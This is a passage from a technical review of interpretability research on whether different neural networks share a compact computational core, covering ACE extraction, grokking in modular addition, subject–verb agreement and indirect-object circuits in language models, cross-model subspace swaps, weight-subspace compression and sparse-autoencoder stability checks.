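Other work on modular addition is mixed on whether weight decay reduces the number of frequencies a network uses. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) proves that a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer uses all frequencies when its margin between right and wrong answers is the largest possible for weights of a given size. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) reports that networks trained with a small penalty on their weights approach such a solution, in which each neuron uses a single frequency. In the two-layer networks analysed in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), however, weight decay removes some frequencies and leaves others, depending on the random starting weights. Zhong and colleagues also conjecture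 that weight decay prunes secondary circles, which remain visible in their networks but hardly affect the predictions.

Both effects may be real, since a penalty can eliminate weak frequencies early in training and later spread the computation over more frequencies. Schiffman's comparison with and without weight decay is good evidence of inflation in his setting, but it covers three networks and one modulus.

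### How redundancy affects grokking and core size

Schiffman also uses the minimum-norm argument to predict how long grokking takes. In his model, the lead grows towards a final value m* as m(t) = m*(1 − e^(−ωt)), where ω is the strength of weight decay. A larger modulus allows more frequencies, so he takes m* to be proportional to p. If the network generalizes once the lead passes a fixed threshold, the delay after memorization is

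τ = −Ω log(1 − p_crit/p),

where Ω and p_crit are constants to be fitted. The delay should therefore be shorter for larger moduli and roughly inversely proportional to weight decay. In one-layer transformers, the delay varied as ω to the power −1.02. For moduli from 31 to 101 the formula fitted very closely (R² = 0.998), with a delay of about 1,580 steps at p = 53 and 720 at p = 101.

Larger moduli also provide more training examples, which could shorten the delay on their own. Schiffman tested this by enlarging the training set while keeping the modulus at 31, for instance by giving each number several interchangeable names. The delay stayed within about a third of the value predicted for 31, while predictions based on the amount of data were off by a factor of two to four. The modulus is therefore the more likely cause, but a two-parameter curve can fit closely even if some of the assumptions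 behind it are wrong.

The number of dimensions in an extracted core depends on how the network was trained and for how long. Schiffman suggests lowering weight decay towards zero soon after a network has learned its task, when the core is most compact. This isn't possible with a finished model trained by someone else. Redundancy also makes the two ablation tests give different core sizes. At epoch 2,000, the first 10 ACE directions were enough to preserve accuracy, but he had to remove 18 to bring it down to chance. Any report of a core size should therefore include the test used to measure it.

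### One axis for subject–verb agreement

In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, the only language models Schiffman tested were from the GPT-2 family. The current version covers six models from four families, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The task is to choose a verb that agrees with its subject even when a noun of the opposite number comes between them, as in "The key to the cabinets". The score f adds the logits of "are" and "were" and subtracts those of "is" and "was". Schiffman used 600 prompts for extraction and another 600 for testing.

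In every model, ACE found a single dominant direction in one of the last layers. The table gives the AUC, which here is the probability that a plural subject scores higher than a singular one. Flipping reflects the activation along the core direction, so that a plural value becomes an equally strong singular one.

| Model | Layer of the core | Full model | Core kept | Core removed | Core flipped |
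|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11 of 12 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 22 of 24 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 of 36 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 28 of 32 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 42 of 42 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 62 of 64 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

The core alone does better than the full model, and removing it leaves an AUC well below chance (0.5), which means that the other directions still carry information about number but point towards the wrong verb. The distracting noun is a likely reason for both results. It always had the opposite number to the subject in these prompts, so removing the core may leave the noun's influence unopposed.

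The prompts also can't distinguish an axis that tracks the subject's number from one that tracks the distractor's number in reverse, because the two nouns' numbers always differ. Schiffman therefore compared methods on prompts in which the two numbers vary independently. ACE passed both ablation tests there, while the direction that the output weights use to separate plural from singular verbs was sufficient but not necessary. The difference between the mean activations for plural and singular subjects nearly coincided with the ACE axis (average cosine similarity 0.92), so a standard steering vector would have worked almost as well for this task.

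To compare models, Schiffman projected each prompt's activation onto each model's axis and correlated the resulting numbers. The correlations were 0.92–0.97 within the GPT-2 family and 0.62–0.94 between families. Part of this agreement is unavoidable, since any two axes that distinguish singular from plural subjects will correlate. The correlations remained positive after he controlled for whether each of the two nouns was singular or plural, which suggests that the models also agree on how strongly a prompt calls for one verb form.

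The axis also controls the text that the models write. Schiffman flipped it during generation whenever one of the four verbs was likely to come next, just strongly enough to reverse the preference. GPT-2 Medium then continued the opening of the Declaration of Independence with "all men is created equal". Errors also occurred with verbs that the score didn't include, such as "have" after a singular subject, so the axis seems to represent grammatical number in general. But it lies so close to the output that it reveals little about how the models identify the subject.

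### Two sites for indirect object identification

The fourth task, indirect object identification, requires several steps. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to detect that John appears twice and output the other name. An earlier study traced this task in GPT-2 Small to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Schiffman used the same six models and built pairs of prompts that differ only in which name repeats. Instead of H, he used the difference between the activations in each pair, which cancels whatever the two prompts have in common.

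He first extracted a core of 7–21 dimensions from one layer of each model, at the last token of the prompt. Keeping only the core preserved the right answer (AUC 1.00), and flipping it reversed the answer (0.02 or less). But removing it had almost no effect in five of the six models (0.95–1.00) and only lowered GPT-2 Medium's AUC to 0.80. The core is therefore sufficient but not necessary, possibly because later layers can gather the same information again from earlier tokens, which the ablation leaves untouched.

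Schiffman then extracted cores at two sites: the second mention of the repeated name, a quarter to halfway through the network, and the last token, about three quarters of the way through or later. For each model, he looked for the smallest pair of cores that preserved the answer when he kept them, reversed it when he flipped either one, and reduced the AUC to 0.55 or less when he removed both. In the table, the first number in each sum is for the repeated name and the second is for the last token. The last column gives the AUC after removal on prompts with new sentence patterns and names.

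| Model | Width | Dimensions sufficient | Dimensions for both tests | AUC after removal, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 4 + 2 | 14 + 2 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 1,024 | 6 + 18 | 12 + 37 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 6 + 17 | 24 + 38 | 0.60 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 4,096 | 16 + 8 | 32 + 35 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 3,584 | 12 + 14 | 64 + 79 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 5,120 | 33 + 18 | 60 + 48 | 0.68 |

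In total, 16 to 143 dimensions pass both tests on the prompts Schiffman used to choose them. Sufficiency and control carried over to new prompts, where keeping the cores gave an AUC above 0.99 and flipping either one gave less than 0.07. Necessity carried over less well, since only GPT-2 Medium stayed below the 0.55 cutoff. On a second set of new prompts, all three GPT-2 models met the cutoff, but the larger models needed bigger cores of 96 to 256 dimensions. As in modular addition, disrupting the task takes more dimensions than performing it, and Schiffman suggests that core inflation may be the cause.

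At the repeated name, a single axis, the average difference between paired prompts, was enough to read the answer from the core, but shifting the activation along it didn't reliably change the model's choice. Adding the difference between the two names alone didn't reliably change it either, but making both changes together reversed the answer in all six models. The core thus seems to encode both which name it is and that the name has occurred before.

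### An operator that carries over between models

Schiffman then fitted a linear operator A to ordinary activations, without interventions, to predict the core state at the last token from the core state at the repeated name. To test it, he replaced a prompt's core state at the repeated name with that of the paired prompt and measured how the core state at the last token changed. The operator predicted 61–87% of this change, compared with about 0% for an operator fitted to shuffled pairs. This is stronger evidence than the eigenvalues of the Markov chain, because the operator predicts the effect of an intervention that was not in the data used to fit it.

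An operator from one model also works in another after a change of coordinates. Schiffman fitted linear maps between the models' cores on half of 652 shared prompt pairs and tested on the other half. Averaged over all 30 ordered pairs of models, the transferred operator predicted 60% of the change, compared with 77% for the model's own. GPT-2 Small raises the average because its core at the last token has only two dimensions and is easy to predict (89%). For the other five models, the averages are 55% for transferred operators and 76% for their own. The models therefore share much, but not all, of how the first core affects the second.

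This experiment is the newest in the paper. The abstract in the ICML 2026 programme covers Schiffman's other three experiments but not this one.

### Swapping subspaces between networks

Schiffman compares cores through correlations and predictions, but does not insert one network's core state into another. Grant's method, *Model Alignment Search* (2025), is based on such swaps. It builds on distributed alignment search, which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced to find a subspace of one network that plays the role of a variable in a human-written algorithm. Grant's method looks for subspaces in two networks that can play each other's role.

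Each network i has a rotation Qᵢ (with an overall scale) that puts the relevant information into the first k coordinates. To transfer this information from an activation h_B in network B to an activation h_A in network A, one computes

h_A′ = Q_A⁻¹[(I − D)Q_A h_A + D Q_B h_B],

where D keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero. In the two-model example with k = 1, Q_A leaves A's state (s, u) alone and Q_B turns B's state into (s, v). The swap gives A the value of s from B's input while u stays as it was, and A outputs B's answer.

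Training adjusts only the rotations. The loss penalizes the receiving network's behaviour after a swap when it differs from what the transferred information implies. Training includes swaps from A to B, from B to A, and between different inputs to the same network. The swaps within one network make the method less likely to use directions that don't affect the behaviour. Grant scores a pair of networks by accuracy after swaps on new data and reports the score for the worst swap direction.

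The main tests used small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry a state forward. The networks had to count between 1 and 20 symbols and then produce the same number of responses. Grant could transfer this behaviour between networks trained from different random seeds through as few as 4 of their 128 dimensions. Ordinary model stitching, which replaces the receiving network's whole state with a mapped state from the other, worked almost perfectly with two. Stitching can succeed even if the two networks represent the task differently, because it can draw on directions that the source network never uses and only has to produce one working state for each possible behaviour. Its lower number therefore doesn't mean that the shared core is smaller.

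Swaps can also reveal differences that similarity scores miss. A recurrent network and a transformer trained on the counting task looked similar by two standard measures, but swaps between their hidden states largely failed. The recurrent network stores a running count in its state, while the transformer recomputes the count at each step from the earlier symbols. Recurrent networks trained on different numeric tasks, such as counting and rounding, were also only partly interchangeable, although each had a subspace that held its own count.

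In a more practical test, Grant fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on toxic or non-toxic text. For toxic models, exchanging states worked better with other toxic models than with non-toxic ones. For non-toxic models, the type of partner made no significant difference. All the models started from the same weights, and there were only three seeds of each kind, so this is a first indication that the method could help diagnose a suspect model.

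Model Alignment Search tests whether two networks' subspaces are interchangeable, while ACE estimates which subspace each network needs. A successful swap is stronger evidence of shared content than a correlation between two cores. However, Model Alignment Search trains its rotations to make the swaps work, and Grant acknowledges that it cannot guarantee that it removes irrelevant activity. ACE calculates its subspace without using intervention results, so it has less opportunity to find a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. One could combine the methods by extracting each network's core with ACE and then swapping the contents, but neither paper reports doing this.

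### The analyst has to name the task

ACE's main limit is that someone must choose the task before extraction starts. The score and the prompts determine which core it finds, and a core for subject–verb agreement gives no information about anything else the model does. A shared dictionary, by contrast, can reveal features that nobody was looking for.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes more demanding methods, such as distributed alignment search, in which the analyst first proposes an algorithm and then searches the activations for its variables. ACE requires only a score, so it can find a core without a theory of how the network computes the answer, but that core may contain more than one mechanism. Zhong and colleagues found that networks trained on modular addition often run several imperfect versions of an algorithm in parallel. ACE would put them all into one subspace,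 and the ablation tests would not separate them.

The choice of score is obvious for a small network with one task, but for a language model it requires a precise question and prompts that vary the right quantity and little else. Even the agreement prompts needed a second version. Schiffman regards doing this systematically across many behaviours as an open problem.

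## Whether the core behaves like a small model

Calling a shared core a small model can mean four different things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The core is compact | A count of the dimensions or features that pass an ablation test |
| The core can replace the full activation | The large network's outputs stay the same when it keeps only the core |
| The core can run alone | The core's own state and update rules produce the outputs, without the large network |
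| The core resembles a small trained network | A small network trained from scratch has the same features, mechanisms and errors |

Schiffman's ablation showed that the three-dimensional core he found for the four-state process can replace the full 64-dimensional activation. But the network still has to compute that activation before anyone can project it onto the core, so the core does not run alone. Showing that the core behaves like a small model would require comparing it with a second network, for example one with three-dimensional activations trained on the same sequences.

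### Replacing the full activation

Most of the existing evidence comes from replacing activations inside a network. Schiffman's ablations and SharedSAE's spliced reconstructions change the activation at one or two layers and let the rest of the network run as usual. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* covers many layers at once. It builds on cross-layer transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that approximate a network's computation. Each latent takes the activation at one layer as input and contributes to the outputs of later layers. The paper trains one set of latents for a pair of large vision models and calls the result Universal Circuits. The loss keeps most latents inactive and keeps the outputs close to those of the original models.

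For an image class such as "rabbit", pruning removes the latents a model does not need to recognize the class. The remaining latents form that model's class circuit. The latents in both models' circuits are the few hundred shared features that give 89–98% of the full circuits' accuracy.

The shared latents' accuracy is compared with that of the full circuit, not the original network. The full circuit leaves out whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce and whatever pruning removed. If the full circuit had 90% of the original network's accuracy, for example, the shared latents would have only 80–88% of the original network's accuracy.

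Hundreds of other latents per pair remain in only one model's circuit, although they belong to the shared dictionary. The paper attributes this to the two models weighting the same concepts differently. A complement test would remove the shared latents and run each model on the rest. If accuracy collapsed, the shared latents would be necessary as well as sufficient. The abstract gives the size of the complement but not its accuracy, so the 89–98% is evidence only that the shared latents are sufficient. Sufficiency and necessity can differ, as they did in Schiffman's modular addition networks.

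The paper also reports transferring a class from one model to another without further training the receiving model. Like Grant's swaps, this is better evidence than matching accuracy, because the shared latents have to work in a network that did not previously use them for that class.

Average accuracy can hide large errors on particular inputs. MATS, an AI safety research programme, lists an evaluation of three published circuits in which researchers looked for the inputs where each circuit's output differed most from the full model's. The circuits for indirect object identification and for completing code documentation did not behave like the full model even on ordinary inputs from the original task. A core meant to stand in for a network should therefore pass the same worst-case test.

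Another test is whether a core reaches its answer in the same way as the full circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) takes circuits found under different input conditions in a single Pythia model, keeps what they have in common, and measures the probability of the correct answer after each layer. In four models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, the core's probabilities rose and fell almost exactly with the full circuit's (correlations of at least 0.997), and at nearly the same depth. Each of these cores comes from one network, but the comparison would work equally well for a core shared by several.

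A circuit that is sufficient for one task may consist mostly of components that other tasks also use. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that a few important components are specific to each task, but circuits for different tasks share most of their attention heads and other large components. Running a task separately from the rest of a language model would therefore require keeping many of these shared components.

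### Running the core alone

To run without the large network, a core needs three functions of its own: one that turns the input into a core state, one that updates the state, and one that turns the state into an output. For the four-state process, one could write such a model by hand, because the state is the current symbol. A table would hold the average core state for each symbol, and a matrix would turn the core state into four scores. With three dimensions, the table and the matrix would each contain 12 numbers.

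Cores extracted from language models are much further from running alone. Schiffman's linear operator for indirect object identification covers one link between two cores, and the large network still has to compute the first core's state and turn the second core's state into a word. Cross-layer transcoders come closer, since they replace computation as well as activations. But they usually take the attention patterns from the original network, in which case they can't run without it.

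### Rebuilding vision transformers from 16 directions

Compressing the weights instead of the activations does produce networks that run alone. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, stack the weight matrices of many networks with the same architecture, layer by layer. They subtract a mean and use singular value decomposition to find a few directions that account for most of the remaining variation. In the simplest version, they then approximate the weights of network m as

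W⁽ᵐ⁾ ≈ μ + UC⁽ᵐ⁾.

All networks share the mean μ and the directions in U, and only the coefficients C⁽ᵐ⁾ differ. A two-sided version finds shared directions for the rows and the columns of each matrix.

The best-known example from Kaushik and colleagues uses about 500 vision transformers from Hugging Face. They report that 16 directions per layer capture most of the variance, and that storing all the networks this way takes about 100 times less memory, not counting the first and last layers. They measured the accuracy of only a handful of rebuilt networks. For the four or five that had been used to find the directions, accuracy was 94.1%, compared with 94.4% for the originals. For another four or five that had not, it was 87.8%, compared with 91.3% for the originals.

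The main text describes these networks as having varied initializations, but the appendix lists them as fine-tuned versions of vit-base-patch16-224, a public model. If they all started from that model, the result is much less surprising. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little, so the average of the networks, which is μ in the two-sided version, stays close to the original model. Adding μ back restores most of what the original model learned, and the 16 directions only have to describe how the networks differ.

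The paper's theory has the same limitation. It links a network's weights to its behaviour only for models that stay close to shared pretrained weights, and Kaushik and colleagues offer it as motivation rather than proof of universality. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) separately reports that a coarse signal of the shared base model survives further training, whereas the alignment of the weights' main directions varies with the amount of training data and the training algorithm.

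A shared parent does not fully explain why a few directions cover most of the changes, because 500 unrelated changes to one parent could point in 500 different directions. Kaushik and colleagues also studied 500 adapters, which are small trained additions to a frozen model, all made for Mistral-7B. They rebuilt the adapters for nine tasks using directions from the others and scored how closely the model's text matched reference answers. The original adapters scored 73.7. The rebuilt ones scored 55.8 with directions from 50 other adapters and 72.3 with directions from 450. Fine-tuning on many tasks therefore seems to change this model in related ways, but it takes a few hundred adapters to find them.

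### Networks trained from scratch

Networks that start from different random weights are a better test of universality. Kaushik and colleagues used nine ResNet-50 image classifiers trained separately on photographs, faces, medical scans, digits and other data. They rebuilt five, each time using directions estimated from the other eight. The rebuilt classifiers' average accuracy depended on how much of the weights' variance the directions covered.

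| Variance covered | Accuracy after rebuilding |
|---|---|
| 60% | 56.7% |
| 80% | 77.9% |
| 90% | 80.4% |
| 95% | 80.9% |
| Original networks | 81.0% |

The shared parent objection does not apply here, but the shared object is much smaller. The directions describe single kernels, the small grids of weights that a convolutional network slides across an image. A 3×3 kernel has nine weights, so its subspace has at most nine dimensions. A 1×1 kernel has only one weight, which leaves nothing to compress, and 36 of the 52 convolutional layers after the first in a standard ResNet-50 use 1×1 kernels. Each network also keeps its own coefficients, about 2.1 million at 80% of the variance. The result is good evidence that separately trained networks use similar local patterns, such as edges, but it does not show that they combine these patterns in the same way.

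Using single kernels also avoids the problem of neuron order. Reordering a layer's neurons changes the order of its kernels but not the kernels themselves, so it doesn't affect the shared directions. Reordering does change a transformer's full weight matrices, which the method matches only by shape. Two transformers trained from different seeds could therefore do the same thing but appear to have little in common, unless someone first aligned their neurons.

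Kaushik and colleagues tested full matrices from separately trained networks, but only on 20 small networks that each generate a single 3D shape. When the networks were rebuilt from directions covering 95% of the variance, the average distance between their shapes and the true ones rose from 0.051 to 0.087. Covering that much variance will preserve much of any network, so the important comparison is between the number of directions these networks need and the number unrelated matrices need. There seems to be no independent test on large transformers trained from scratch, and the position paper *Position* (2026) calls the evidence for such subspaces "still preliminary".

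Even if the hypothesis is right, it is about describing many networks compactly. A rebuilt vision transformer has the same layers and activation width as the original. Sixteen directions in weight space do not imply a 16-dimensional core in its activations.

### Mapping a small language model into a larger one

Researchers can test whether a large network contains something like a small one by comparing it directly with a small network. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) did this with three pairs of language models, each pair sharing a model family and a tokenizer. For a chosen layer of the small model, they picked the layer of the large model with the most similar activations. They then trained one affine map from the small model's activations to the large model's and another in the opposite direction, penalizing errors both in predicting the other model's activations and in recovering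 the originals after a round trip.

They first tested the maps by running the small model's lower layers, mapping the result up, and finishing with the large model's upper layers. In a second test, they mapped the large model's activation down to the small model's coordinates and back. The table gives the loss for predicting the next token (lower is better).

| Pair | Small model | Large model | Small model's lower layers, large model's upper layers | Large model after a round trip |
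|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 Small and Medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.66 |

For GPT-2, the combined model does about as well as the small model alone. For the other pairs it does worse, so the large model's upper layers cannot fully use what the small model provides.

The round trip is closer to a test of a core. In GPT-2 Medium, it forces a 1,024-dimensional activation through the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, and the loss rises by only 0.04. At that layer, the large model can therefore perform almost as well using only the part of its activation that a linear map can express in the small model's coordinates. But 768 dimensions are three quarters of the original width, and the top 768 principal components of GPT-2 Medium's own activations might do as well without a small model. In Gemma,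 the round trip raises the loss by 0.30, which leaves the 9B model performing worse than the 2B model.

### Transferring dictionaries, probes and steering vectors

Affine maps can also carry a sparse autoencoder from the small model to the large one. One maps the large model's activation down, applies the small model's autoencoder and maps the result back up. If P↓ and P↑ are the matrices of the two maps, the new encoder and decoder are

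W′ₑ = P↓Wₑ, W′_d = W_dP↑,

and the biases change accordingly. The new autoencoder works directly on the large model, but not very well. From Gemma-2 2B to 9B, the unexplained share of the variance doubled from 0.21 to 0.42. Part of the reason is that the transferred autoencoder can detect and write features only in a subspace no wider than the small model.

The transferred weights are more useful as a starting point for training. On the Pythia pair, an autoencoder that started from them reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than one that started from random weights. The abstract gives the upper figure, 50%. The comparison counts the computation used to fit the maps but assumes that the small model's autoencoder already exists. For small dictionaries, fitting the maps can take more computation than it saves.

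Chen and colleagues also transferred linear probes between the Pythia models. On average across eight classification datasets, a probe trained on the 70M model's activations and applied to the 160M model's mapped activations was about as accurate as one trained directly on the 160M model. They tested steering vectors on Gemma, trying to make it answer English prompts in another European language. The transferred vectors worked on average, but they worked about as well as the model's own vectors for some languages and hardly worked at all for others. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

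### Features that transfer badly

To find out which features survive the transfer, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping their structure but changing their content. "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish." They called a latent structural if it was active on all versions of a sentence, and semantic otherwise. A latent for the last comma in a list, for example, would be structural. They then correlated each latent's estimated effect on the next token before and after transfer from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium.

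Structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic latents tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that large models use their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings, while the more structural part of language modelling stays similar. This would fit the idea of a small model inside a large one. However, "semantic" is the default category, so it would also include latents that respond erratically, which could explain some of the bad transfers.

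Some latents with a known function kept it after transfer. Two latents in GPT-2 Small that influence the model's confidence, rather than which word it predicts, still had the expected properties. Another latent, which turns off an attention head, also did so in GPT-2 Medium, but there it activated a head as well.

Similar features can still belong to different mechanisms. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) predicts a larger model's circuits from the importance of each component in a small model, by learning which components correspond. Over two model families and six tasks, the predicted circuits often reproduced the larger model's behaviour, but the transfer was only partial. The correspondence is trained to make the larger circuit work, so success is weaker evidence of resemblance than a match between circuits found independently. *Pattern Selectivity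 is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares three models of about 1 billion parameters with different architectures. They implement the same composed tasks through different circuits, so similar size alone does not lead to similar mechanisms.

### The argument from frequency

There is a theoretical reason to expect a shared core to resemble a small model. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud and colleagues proposed that networks learn discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, roughly in order of how often they are useful. Suppose piece k is useful with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1), and lacking it costs the same amount each time. A model that has learned the first n pieces then has an excess loss proportional to

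Σ p_k over all k > n, which is about n^−α/α times a constant.

This account reproduces the observation that loss falls as a power of model size, provided that larger models learn more pieces. It also implies that a small model knows the most frequent pieces and a large model knows those and more. If a small model learns the first 1,000 pieces and two large models learn the first 10,000, all three share exactly what the small model knows.

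But the two large models share all 10,000 pieces. If learning always followed the same order, a core extracted only from large models would be as big as a large model. The core shrinks towards the frequent pieces only if each network learns a random subset of the rarer ones. Suppose each network has a 99% chance of learning one piece and a 90% chance of learning another. The chance that twenty networks all learn the first piece is 82%, but the chance that they all learn the second is only 12%. The size of the core would therefore depend on the number of networks, and the core would not necessarily match a particular small model.

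Some findings fit the argument. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* cites companion work in which general-purpose circuits appear within the first 0.3–2% of training tokens. These circuits include heads that attend to the previous token and heads that continue a sequence seen earlier in the text, which are useful in almost any text. Chen and colleagues also found that steering vectors transferred better for more common languages. But they fitted their maps on general internet text, which may contain too little of the rarer languages to align them well, so the poorer transfer could come from the maps rather than the models.

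Among vision models, however, the average universality of a model's dimensions was almost unrelated to its size. If small models contain mostly the shared part, they should score higher. Frequency is also unlikely to be the only factor, since a common pattern can be hard to learn and a rare one easy. Two networks can also learn the same common pattern but compute it differently.

One could test this directly by extracting a core from several large models and then training small models from scratch on the same data. If the core behaves like a small model, the small models should have the features in the core and lack most of those outside it, and how often a feature appears in the training data should predict which group it belongs to. A large model restricted to its core should also make the same mistakes as the small models. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Schiffman made this comparison,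 so the argument remains a plausible inference.

### Small models trained for the purpose

Another way to get a model small enough to study is to train one directly. In distillation, a small network (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a large one (the teacher). The student runs on its own, and one can measure how often it agrees with the teacher on new inputs. But networks that behave the same way can work differently inside, so an explanation of the student may not apply to the teacher. A core, by contrast, is part of the large network, and ablation can show that the network depends on it, but it usually cannot run on its own.

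One could test whether a student has learned the teacher's core by swapping their states, as Grant did between networks. If the swap worked in both directions, the student and teacher would share at least the variables it transfers.

OpenAI researchers have tried to build this connection into training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which nearly all weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation mark in computer code, they could prune the model to a circuit small enough to follow by hand. These sparse models are separate from any existing dense model, in which most weights are nonzero. To explain a dense model, they trained a sparse one alongside maps, called bridges, that convert activations between the two at each layer. Researchers can then change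 an interpretable part of the sparse model, pass the change through a bridge into the dense model, and use its effect there to test whether the explanation carries over.

A bridged sparse model could in principle satisfy more of the four claims than an extracted core, because it runs on its own and its links to the dense model can be tested. However, it need not be small, because its simplicity comes from having few connections rather than few dimensions. Gao and colleagues call their results on existing dense models preliminary, and they struggled to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

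## Checking that the core is not an artefact

A search for common structure usually returns a result, even when the networks have learned nothing in common. The simplest explanation to rule out is chance, which researchers can test by running the same analysis on subspaces that should share nothing.

### Similarity expected by chance

Schiffman trained twelve networks on the four-state process and compared the three-dimensional cores of all 66 pairs by CCA. He then repeated the comparison with random three-dimensional subspaces. Their first two canonical correlations were 0.89 and 0.65, high enough to be mistaken for a real result. Only the third correlation clearly separated the random subspaces from the real cores, at 0.16 compared with 0.95.

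Random subspaces probably agree this well because all the networks read the same sequences. The current symbol affects the activations along many directions, so a random subspace usually carries some information about it, and CCA finds the combinations on which two subspaces agree best. The lowest of the three correlations is safer to report than their average, which is 0.57 even for random subspaces.

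Untrained networks are a stricter control. Schiffman applied his extraction method to them and found correlations of 0.90, 0.79 and 0.45. These networks have learned nothing, so the similarity must come from their architecture and inputs, as it did for the untrained vision networks in Chen and Bonner's study. Ablation distinguishes real cores from random subspaces more clearly. Removing a random three-dimensional subspace left accuracy at 0.75, while removing the core reduced it to chance in all twelve networks.

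In language models, two cores can also correlate simply because both encode the right answer. For indirect object identification, Schiffman therefore removed everything that the task's variables and the sentence template could explain, and compared what was left. The three leading correlations between models were 0.65, 0.58 and 0.52. After he shuffled the prompts so that the rows no longer corresponded, they were 0.29, 0.25 and 0.23. The difference is evidence that the cores share more than the answer, although CCA can find this much agreement even between unrelated rows.

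A claim that a core is compact needs its own control. When Schiffman took directions for modular addition in random order from the same 53-dimensional space, the two ablation tests needed 44 and 49 of them on average, instead of the 10 and 18 needed with his method's ranking. The core's small size therefore depends on that ranking.

### Whether the same latents come back

If a core consists of SAE latents, the next check is to retrain the SAE on the same network with a different seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*, found that two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their latents. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, report higher figures for SAEs trained on a Gemini text-embedding model. They count two latents as a match if their dictionary directions have a cosine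 similarity of at least 0.7, and they allow each latent only one match.

| Latents in the dictionary | Active per input | Matched in a second seed |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54.5% |

The largest dictionary also has twice as many active latents, which could account for part of the drop. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) varied only the number of active latents on GPT-2. Increasing it from 32 to 64 reduced the share of stable latents from 62% to 52%.

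Peng and colleagues nonetheless draw an optimistic conclusion. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atomic" features from a fixed list. Under further conditions, they prove that a well-trained SAE with m latents recovers feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

where pᵢ is the share of inputs on which the feature is active, T(m) is the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. A larger dictionary should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones, and the seeds would disagree mostly about the rare ones. In line with this, 72.6% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. The guarantee itself is weak. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of features sure to be recovered grows only with the square root of m, although in simulations the SAEs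 recovered many more.

Stability within one model is also weak evidence of agreement between models. When Peng and colleagues matched the 131,072-latent dictionaries of the Gemini model and a Nemotron embedding model, about 11,000 latents (8%) had activations that correlated at 0.7 or more, and 27,000 (21%) at 0.5 or more. They did not train SAEs with a second seed at this size, so we cannot tell how much of the mismatch comes from the SAEs and how much from the models.

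### Which latents are unstable

Gerasimov and colleagues measured stability latent by latent. They trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a match for each latent in the first. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of them. About 52% of latents were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Of these figures, the 75% is the one to compare with Paulo and Belrose's 30%, since both describe how much two dictionaries overlap.

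Unstable latents had little effect on GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off groups of stable latents and groups of unstable ones, making the unstable groups four times as large because unstable latents were active less often. Switching off the unstable groups still changed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents also mentioned substrings more often (39%, compared with 11% for stable latents). Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents, but about 8% remained after 10 billion tokens.

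The type of SAE affects stability too. With an ordinary sparsity penalty instead of a fixed number of active latents, only 0.3% of latents were unstable, but the dictionary explained 83% of the variance rather than 89%. A researcher can therefore make a dictionary look more reproducible by accepting a worse reconstruction, so stability and variance explained are best reported together.

Latents can have readable descriptions even when the model has learned nothing, so it also helps to check whether they recur when the SAE is retrained. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found that automatic descriptions of the latents could still score highly. But few of these latents recurred across seeds, whereas many did in the trained model.

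### Different directions in the same subspace

A latent that does not reappear may have been replaced by other latents that cover the same part of activation space. Suppose one SAE represents a three-dimensional subspace with latents along its three axes, and another has a latent along (1, 1, 1)/√3. That latent lies within the subspace, but its cosine similarity with each axis is only 0.58, so it has no match at a threshold of 0.7.

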